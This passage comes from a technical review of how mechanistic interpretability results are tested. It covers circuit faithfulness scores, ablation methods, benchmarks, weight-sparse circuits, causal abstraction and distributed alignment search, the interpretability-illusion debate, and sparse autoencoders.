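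Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing, which makes the circuit look too weak. When Miller and colleagues divided first, they got substantially higher scores, which make the circuit look too strong.

Averaging first gives more weight to prompts on which the model has a strong preference. Dividing first counts every prompt equally, but the ratio becomes very large when the model's logit difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues saw scores of tens of thousands of percent on some prompts. Neither method shows that the circuit in the example is off by a factor of two on both prompts. We could instead average the absolute errors, which are 2 and 1. Their mean is 1.5, which is large compared with the model's average logit difference of 2.5.

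The real circuit has this problem too. Its scores varied so much between prompts that Miller and colleagues concluded it is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

An average can also hide rare behaviour, such as a model's errors, which may matter most to an auditor. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses IOI to study whether circuits explain these errors. GPT-2 Small ranks the wrong name above the right one on less than 1% of ordinary IOI prompts, so a circuit could fail to reproduce all of these errors and still get almost the same average score.

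### A transformer with a known program

We could try to settle these disputes by testing on a network whose correct circuit we already know. The tool Tracr makes this possible by compiling a program into a transformer's weights, with no training. Miller and colleagues studied one such network, X-Proportion, which outputs, at each position in a string of letters, the proportion of letters so far that are x. For y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

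One edge runs from the input straight to an attention head in the second layer. The network uses this edge only to get the position of each letter. Does the edge belong in the circuit?

- With zero ablation, the positional information disappears and the network fails, so the edge belongs in the circuit.
- With resample ablation, the replacement comes from another string. The third letter of that string is still in third position, so the positional information survives and the edge can be left out.

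Conmy and others had earlier used this network to test three automatic methods for finding circuits, including ACDC, which ablates edges one at a time and drops those that make little difference. All three methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it, but Conmy and others compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, which none of the methods fully recovered. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and compared the results of all three with the circuit that resample ablation requires. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

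They conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit: "The ablation partly determines the task." Someone has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. In IOI, too, the task depends on the ablation. Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Ablating with averages over three-name prompts leaves that behavior in place, so it tests only how the model chooses between names.

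Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the researcher's choice, but only to a limited extent. Nobody disagrees about how X-Proportion works, since the whole program is known. The edge helps explain why the network can compute the proportion at all, but not why two strings of the same length get different answers. Once the researcher chooses which of these to explain, the network determines whether the edge belongs.

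### Is one ablation better than the others?

Someone could reply that some ablations are worse than others, so a disagreement between them needn't show that the task is ambiguous. Li and Janson (2024) give the best argument for this in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, where they distinguish two kinds of damage that replacing an activation can do. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing adds false information, for example by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by putting it in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion should count when we measure a component's importance.

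Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the task. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the full model's. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always outputs a, and let a* be the value that minimizes it. Any other ablation that ignores the current input uses either a different constant or a random value, so its loss is either g at another value or an average of g over several values. Neither can be lower than g(a*). Since a* also contains no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss from these other methods to spoofing.

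On IOI, optimal ablation of the median component caused only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as ablation with averages. Wang and colleagues' circuit also looked much better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson think this supports their method, because Wang and colleagues had studied the model carefully and had probably found the important parts. But that assumes the original circuit is about right, which is one of the things we wanted to test, and the circuit had already failed the hardest completeness test.

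Optimal ablation gives a principled way to measure how well the model could do without a component, but it still requires other choices. The best constant depends on which prompts we use and how we measure loss. In X-Proportion, the constants can supply the positional information only if each position may have its own constant, in which case the edge drops out of the circuit.

It also favours the circuit, since it chooses the values outside the circuit to make the circuit work as well as possible. A low loss then shows that these components can do the task under favourable conditions, but not that the full model does it the same way. The reply to Miller and colleagues therefore only partly succeeds, because there are good reasons to prefer one ablation to another, but usually only once we know what the test is for.

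### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark can at least make everyone use the same test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is one for circuit discovery. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models. It fixes the altered prompts that supply the replacement activations, because Mueller and colleagues agree that these largely define the task. For example, if the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

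Their measure of faithfulness is similar to logit difference recovered, but it also subtracts the score of a model with everything ablated:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer to the altered prompt. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and plot it against size. They noticed that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they defined two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

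Only CMD measures whether the circuit behaves like the model, because CPR is higher for circuits that do the task more strongly than the model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, one entry that combined several methods had the highest CPR, 2.43, so on average its circuits had more than twice the full model's preference for the right answer. The same entry had a CMD of 0.03, close to the best score of 0.02. The method must have produced different circuits for the two scores, because circuits with a CPR of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43.

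*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows the same thing in a comparison of its own method with Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR on the benchmark, but most of its lead came from circuits that overshot the full model, and its CMD was worse.

The benchmark can't show which ablation is best either, because it tests every circuit using altered prompts, which favors circuits found the same way. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, its CMD was 0.03 when it searched using activations from altered prompts, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with a version of optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues had expected altered prompts to do best.

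They also trained a model to do IOI with a known circuit, then measured how well each method ranked the edges in that circuit above the others. A perfect score is 1. EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps, did best with 0.81. Measuring the effect of each edge exactly, without gradients, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. But this exact method had the best CMD, 0.02, on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its low score may be due to having fewer examples, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. The results show that a method can do well on behaviour in one model and badly on finding the right parts in another. Because the models differ, this doesn't prove that a good CMD is misleading.

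The ranking of methods can change from one test to another. EAP-IG was the best method overall in Mueller and colleagues' original comparison, which didn't include ACDC. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which uses a different task, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models. EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2–15%, and needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. A method that finds similar circuits each time doesn't necessarily find faithful ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests a method whose circuits overlap more with one another than EAP-IG's do, but finds no consistent gain in faithfulness.

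### Networks with very few connections

Most of these circuits are hard to read because their parts are whole attention heads and MLP layers, which do many things at once. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to simplify the network itself by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

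They then looked for a small circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. A pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep by minimizing both the loss and the size of the circuit. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the right token, and they usually aimed for 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze each deleted node at its average over the pretraining data, a general body of Python code. At the same loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

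The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues had a good reason to average over pretraining data. In another task, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name intact. A test based on such swaps would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name, but averaging over all kinds of code removes the name too. In early experiments, good scores were easier to get with swapping, but the circuits were less satisfying.

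They also ablated the circuits while leaving everything else in place. This severely damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Finally, they used a circuit to predict a failure. One model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model did close long nested lists incorrectly, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

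Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that also checks the meaning assigned to each part. They defend mean ablation partly by arguing that if it puts the model in an unusual state, this should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for nodes chosen at random, but the pruning algorithm searches for deletions that give a low loss, so it may find the rare combinations that help.

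### Readable but unfaithful circuits

Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) gives evidence that a readable circuit can be unfaithful to its model. Drori trained two-layer weight-sparse transformers on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits. The circuits also looked readable, but several didn't match the full models when Drori compared them.

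The clearest warning came from a nonsense task, which Drori made by changing the correct answers in a pronoun task. In the ordinary task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. In the nonsense version, the correct answer is "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, so "when leo went to the woods," should be followed by "is". There is no reason to expect the full model to do this. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 and more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the larger size is some indication that something is wrong. But a small circuit with a low loss doesn't show that the model has the behaviour, let alone that the circuit is how the model produces it.

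A comment under Drori's post suggests that this happens because many nodes in a large network have strong effects that normally cancel out. A search that chooses which of these nodes to delete can produce almost any result it is optimized for. Pruning then behaves like a form of training and can build a mechanism that the original network never used.

Even on sensible tasks, a pruned circuit can work differently from the full model. One attention head in the full model attends from the last word back to the name, but in the pruned circuit for pronouns it attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and barely to anything else, but it has lost the step in which the model finds the name. Another node detects questions in a pruned circuit but not in the full model. Someone who labelled these nodes by watching the pruned circuit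 would describe the full model incorrectly.

Drori also tested whether circuits generalise as the model does, using prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer: use the gender of the first name, or use the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. On prompts of that kind, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many of them had learned only the second rule, and gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders matched.

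These results don't apply directly to every circuit that Gao and colleagues found, because the models, tasks and ablation methods were different. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori says that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but these would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The results are a criticism of the pruning method, not of training networks with few connections. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* instead tests whether single weights can be understood across all the training data, rather than on one task.

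Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, may be one source of the trouble. Suppose many nodes each add a little to the right answer. If pruning keeps only a few of them, their total is small, but the rescaling makes it large again. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger for the same loss. They generalised better to names of the same gender in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this isn't a complete solution.

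A better score is also hard to find. Drori tried ablating each node separately and checking whether the 20 most important nodes were in the circuit. Every circuit did poorly, but many of the missing nodes seemed to have no readable meaning, and may only have kept the activations in their normal range. It isn't clear that a good explanation should include them.

A more promising idea from the comments is to let an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, instead of ablating them all at once. The adversary tries to make the loss as high as possible, so a circuit that works only because certain ablations happen to cancel out should fail this test. Without limits, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so in the commenter's version it must use the same ablations for a whole batch of prompts.

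## When does a network implement a proposed algorithm?

A circuit identifies which parts of a network matter for a task. A proposed algorithm also assigns each part a role, such as holding the sum of the first two numbers. To test this, researchers change the value at that point and check whether the network then makes the particular mistake they would expect from the algorithm. Overwriting a number with a 9 distinguished bubble sort from selection sort in the same way.

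Researchers call the theory behind these tests causal abstraction. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an early version appeared in 2020, in work on how transformers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The theory compares a network with a high-level algorithm, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A map assigns each variable to a part of the network and translates the activations there into a value of the variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the main requirement as an equation, which in words is:

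translate(network run with intervention i) = algorithm run with translate(i)

Here the intervention i fixes the activations in some part of the network, and translate(i) sets the matching variable in the algorithm to the matching value. The equation has to hold for every intervention that the map covers.

A variable in the proposed algorithm can correspond to several neurons together. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that takes four numbers and computes whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. One neuron computes max(0, x1 − x2) and another computes max(0, x2 − x1). Both are zero when x1 and x2 are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The variable "the first two are equal" therefore corresponds to the pair, since neither neuron alone is enough to determine it.

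### Swapping one sum for another

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. We think it first computes a + b, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. To test this with an interchange intervention, we run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and record the activations of those neurons. We then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded activations. In the algorithm, the matching change sets a + b to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of its usual 6.

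A rival hypothesis is that the neurons hold b + c and the network adds a afterwards. The swap would then bring in 5 + 7 = 12, and the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. Other hypotheses also predict specific outputs.

| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| a alone, or b alone | 9 |
| c alone | 10 |
| a + b | 12 |
| b + c, or a + c | 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 |

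An output of 12 supports our hypothesis. An output of 13 counts against it, but the neurons could then hold either b + c or a + c. The source input (4, 9, 5) can separate these, because the predicted output is 16 for a + b, 15 for b + c and 11 for a + c.

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output / all swaps tested

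If the algorithm has several variables, a single test can swap more than one of them, each from its own source. An IIA of 100% means the network and the algorithm agreed on every swap tested. Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline. In a task with only two answers, the algorithm may predict that half the swaps leave the answer unchanged. An accurate network would then score 50% even if the neurons we picked had no effect on its answer.

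Interchange interventions take every value from a real input instead of using blank or average values. They can still put a network into a state that no real input produces, because one part of the network is processing the source input while the rest is processing the base input.

### Resampling everything else

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stricter test, causal scrubbing. An ordinary interchange intervention changes one variable and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can miss information that travels by a route outside the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing replaces everything that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, then checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

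In the adding network, suppose we believe that one group of neurons holds a + b, another holds c, and nothing else matters. For the base input (1, 2, 3), we can take the first group's activations from any input where a + b is 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and the second group's from any input where c is 3, such as (6, 1, 3). All other activations come from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 3 + 3 = 6. If the first group instead holds b + c and the second holds a, the output is 11 + 6 = 17.

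In a deeper network, we would repeat this at every step, working back from the output to the inputs. The score is usually the share of the network's performance that remains. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the method as turning a hypothesis into a set of activations that we can resample without affecting behaviour. Redwood tried it on a small language model that continues repeated sequences and on a network that classifies strings of parentheses.

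A hypothesis can pass this test and still be uninformative or wrong:

- The vaguer a hypothesis is, the less it allows us to resample. "The output depends on the whole input in some way" allows no resampling at all, so it gets a perfect score.
- A hypothesis can include parts that do nothing. If we wrongly claim that some idle neurons matter, causal scrubbing preserves their value and the output stays correct. Swapping those neurons on their own would expose the mistake, because the predicted change would not happen.
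- The inputs may not separate two hypotheses. If a equals c in every input we test, then a + b always equals b + c, and no resampling among those inputs can show which one the network computes.
- Like the circuit scores, an average can hide large errors on individual inputs.

So causal scrubbing is stricter about what a hypothesis leaves out, but less strict about what it includes. The two tests work best together.

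### Learning where a variable is stored

Both tests require researchers to know which part of the network to examine. Stanford AI Lab notes that if they choose the wrong part, they may miss an algorithm that the network does run. They can also miss it when the network spreads a variable over several neurons that hold other information too.

For example, suppose the adding network has two neurons with activations 0.8p − 0.6c and 0.6p + 0.8c, where p = a + b. Its output is 0.2 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, which equals p + c. With our original inputs, swapping the first neuron gives 6.48 and swapping the second gives 15.52. Neither is 12, so a search through single neurons would reject a correct hypothesis. But if we plot the two activations on a graph and rotate the axes, one new axis measures p and the other measures c. Swapping only the position along the p axis gives 12.

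Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns this rotation. Researchers choose a layer, an algorithm and the number of dimensions that the variable may take up. DAS then repeats these steps over many pairs of inputs:

1. Rotate the layer's activations for the base and the source.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
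3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the network becomes more likely to give the output the algorithm predicts.

The network's weights stay fixed, and researchers measure IIA on pairs they did not use to learn the rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe a success with a trained network that compares pairs of objects, a task similar to the hand-built network's above. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they found the variables after applying a rotation.

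DAS searches for any rotation that makes the network follow the algorithm after a swap. Like the pruning algorithm in the previous section, it could therefore build a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. DAS faces two criticisms of this kind.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can succeed by creating a normally unused route through the network. They illustrate this with a tiny network whose input is a single number x. Its hidden layer holds three numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output always equals x.

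The third number in the hidden layer carries x to the output. The first varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would change the output if it were anything else. A base input of 1 gives the hidden layer (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). We replace the base's component along the diagonal direction, which combines the first two numbers equally, with the source's. The base's hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

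Swapping the third number would give this same output, although we did not change that number. A swap along a diagonal moves both of its numbers by the same amount, so the difference between 1 and 5 in the disconnected number pushes the dormant number away from 0. Anyone who looked only at outputs would conclude that the diagonal direction carries x.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads send the name mover heads a signal about whether to avoid the first or the second name. The signal travels through the residual stream, past an MLP layer (layer 8, counting from 0) that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested each direction by swapping activations along it between sentences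 that differed only in the order of the two names. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. A successful swap makes the model choose the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
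| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name, and a larger fall means it prefers the wrong one. The "connected part" of a direction is the part that later components can read. In the MLP layer, 3,072 activations feed into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on later components. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as connected if the three main name mover heads could read it.

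Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Even when the layer's weights were replaced with random ones, there was a direction with a stronger effect. The MLP direction's success is therefore weak evidence of what that layer learned. The residual stream direction held up much better, and it was similar to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to (a cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 is identical and random directions would score about 0.03).

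### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these directions exist, but they dispute the label and much of the evidence.

They regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything. Their own run of DAS at the same layer gave 4% in the MLP activations and 70% in the residual stream, so anyone using IIA would have correctly picked the residual stream. They also object to measuring the fall in logit difference. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a job, so a component matters if swapping its activations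 removes half of the model's preference, even if that never flips the answer alone. This is a fair point about circuits in general, but it doesn't show that DAS would have misled a researcher in this case.

Makelov and colleagues also made GPT-2 XL, a larger model, give the wrong answer to factual prompts, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, and swaps along these directions often worked, although swapping the whole MLP layer did almost nothing. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to return the source's answer, an algorithm too trivial to explain anything, and would probably fail on other facts. In the later conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), with Geiger as a co-author, partly agree. Their results suggest that the effect is strongest when a direction overfits to a small dataset.

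The deeper disagreement is whether a direction with a large disconnected part can be genuine. Wu and colleagues return to the tiny network and its third number, which everyone agrees carries x. When they swap only the connected part of that direction, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so by this test the genuine direction looks like an illusion.

The result depends on the length of the direction used in the swap. Wu and colleagues leave the connected part at its reduced length, while Makelov and colleagues swap along a direction of full length. At full length the output is 5, and the third number passes. But the diagonal direction passes too, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test works.

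Wu and colleagues are still right on the general point that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction can have a disconnected part without being spurious. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden layer of the tiny network makes the diagonal direction take over the role of the third number, and that nothing in the mathematics favours one set of axes. They argue against such a rotation in GPT-2, where it would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs. They also think it unlikely that every MLP layer on the route holds two strong signals that happen to cancel out.

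They advise using DAS where all the relevant information has to pass, especially in the residual stream, and checking the result in ways that don't depend on the model's final output. This avoids the dormant pathway in most cases, but it doesn't settle which parts of a network are real.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. It can find a variable only if the network represents it along straight lines or flat planes in its activations, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Causal abstraction itself doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, and proved that causal abstraction then becomes almost empty. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that:

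- there are countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose it computes a + b first, but we claim that it computes b + c first. The activations are different for every input, so a flexible enough map can recover a, b and c from them and represent b + c in some of its coordinates. When we swap those coordinates, the output should be 13 if the claim is true. Some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network output 13, so the map can translate the swapped coordinates into that setting. Because the map can do this for any swap, the b + c hypothesis passes every test even though the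 network computes a + b first.

Bubble sort shows why the second condition is important. After one pass, the lists 3, 2, 4, 1 and 2, 3, 4, 1 both become 2, 3, 1, 4. Selection sort would turn them into 1, 2, 4, 3 and 1, 3, 4, 2. Since bubble sort has lost the difference between the two lists, no map can recover selection sort's list from bubble sort's after the first pass. Real networks seem to lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep every input distinct, if we ignore rounding.

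A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, so they also trained maps of different kinds. In one task, a small three-layer MLP decided whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible maps, which were small reversible neural networks, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. Flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on an MLP with random weights.

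The IOI experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, and they could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

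The results for random networks are not full cases of causal abstraction, because the definition also requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes. A network that can't do the task fails this requirement, so checking its ordinary outputs would be enough to reject the explanation. The theorem is more troubling because it applies to networks that do solve the task, where that check doesn't help.

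Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. If researchers allow only rotations, they may miss algorithms that a network runs on variables it represents in some other way, but every algorithm passes the test if they allow any map. They could trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, though nobody has a principled way to set the balance. An earlier debate about probes, small models that predict a property from a network's activations, ended without resolving the same problem.

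How much the first half of the dilemma matters is partly an empirical question. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences represent variables in a way that no rotation can separate. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a variable represented this way in a pretrained large language model. But few researchers have looked without assuming that representations are linear, so this is weak evidence that there are none.

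### Implementing without explaining

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts as an implementation, then ordinary objects run almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the object must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the program. Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's earlier argument, because it holds even with this causal requirement.

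They accept the conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some map, however complicated, makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Such a map provides a way to control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements is a good explanation of what the network does.

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that takes two pairs of inputs. It compares the first pair but doesn't use the result, and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Nothing in the circuit holds the result of comparing the second pair, but a map can recover it from the final answer and the result for the first pair. Under that map, the circuit implements the algorithm "compare each pair, then compare the results". But to set the result of the first comparison by hand, we have to overwrite one part of the circuit and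 replace the rule in another. Many people would deny that the circuit really works this way. Geiger and colleagues think this reaction is about what makes a good explanation, not about implementation.

In Geiger and colleagues' account, the better explanation mainly helps us predict what a system will do after more training or on inputs outside the small sample we usually test. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and we explain this by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. That expectation is reasonable only if the child can apply the same comparison to new kinds of object, and a map we built around the old examples gives no reason to think so. Geiger and colleagues add that good explanations depend on the goals and knowledge of the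 people who use them.

Some of the evidence fits this view. A flexible map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names had low IIA when tested on another. Intervening on Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream flipped 74.8% of predictions on names not used to find it. The models and algorithms differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but we would expect this pattern if the flexible map had memorised its examples and the direction corresponded to something the model uses.

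But testing generalisation doesn't always expose a bad map. On the task with pairs of objects, flexible maps scored over 80% on unseen test examples, even though the network was random. So testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough, and someone has to decide which new kinds of input an explanation should cover. Geiger and colleagues are also partly reassured by how hard the contorted maps are to learn, and report that even flexible ones couldn't be learned. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, this is true of only one algorithm, which stores the first object unchanged and scored about 50% with every map. For the other algorithms, the flexible maps were easy enough to learn.

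The reply also changes what a high IIA can establish. If "implements" covers almost every algorithm that solves the task, an auditor learns very little from showing that a network implements one of them. The interesting claim is that the network's own representations follow the algorithm, and IIA supports that claim only if the map is also limited. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, likewise treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient.

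They propose a different test, which checks whether two networks run the same algorithm without anyone having to specify the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network by this measure, the two probably share an algorithm. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two networks are indistinguishable on this test.

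Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 transformers built to run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Different sorting-based algorithms scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with counting-based ones. On IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits. Researchers don't have to guess an algorithm to use the test, but they still need a correct circuit to decide which components are safe to alter. The test also compares activations only up to a linear transformation, so two networks that run the same algorithm on differently shaped representations could look unrelated.

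## Can a simplified copy of a network explain the original?

Researchers who don't know what algorithm to test for can train a more readable model to imitate part of the network and study the imitation. This gives them a replacement model, a copy of the network in which readable approximations stand in for some components. What they learn about the replacement model is true of the original only if both work in the same way.

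### Rebuilding activations from a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) imitates activations, not a computation. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, most of them zero. Its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and give a common training objective, which in simplified form is:

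rebuilt h = b + Dz

training loss = squared distance between h and rebuilt h + λ × sparsity penalty on z

Each column of D is the direction for one feature, b is a constant, and λ sets how much sparsity counts. Researchers usually report three scores:

- Reconstruction error is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild.
- Sparsity is the average number of features active on each token, often written L0.
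- Loss recovered shows how well the model still predicts text when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one.

The share of loss an SAE recovers depends on the ablation used as a baseline, as circuit scores do. Suppose the model's loss is normally 3, rises to 3.7 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and rises to 10 when zeros replace it. The SAE then recovers 6.3 of the 7 points, or 90%. If we use an average activation instead of zeros and the loss rises only to 5, the same SAE recovers 65%. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) avoids this dependence by reporting the rise in loss itself.

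An SAE can do well on all three scores with features that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network has separate directions for "French" and "legal text", and later layers use them separately. If most of the French in the SAE's training data is legal text, the SAE can learn a single "French legal text" feature and represent those texts with one active feature instead of two. The rebuilt activation is the same on those texts, so the later layers behave the same way and the loss doesn't rise.

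Researchers can check for such errors on artificial data, where they know the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 true features and an SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active on each input. With 20 active, it recovered 98.4% of the true features, but with 50 it recovered only 23.4%. Keeping more features active normally improves reconstruction, so researchers who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error could have picked the one that recovered fewer true features.

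### Certifying a reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the splicing test into a mathematical guarantee. They use measurements of the spliced model to prove an upper limit on the original model's loss. With high probability:

original's loss ≤ spliced loss + loss gap + Δ × missing-feature rate + sampling allowance

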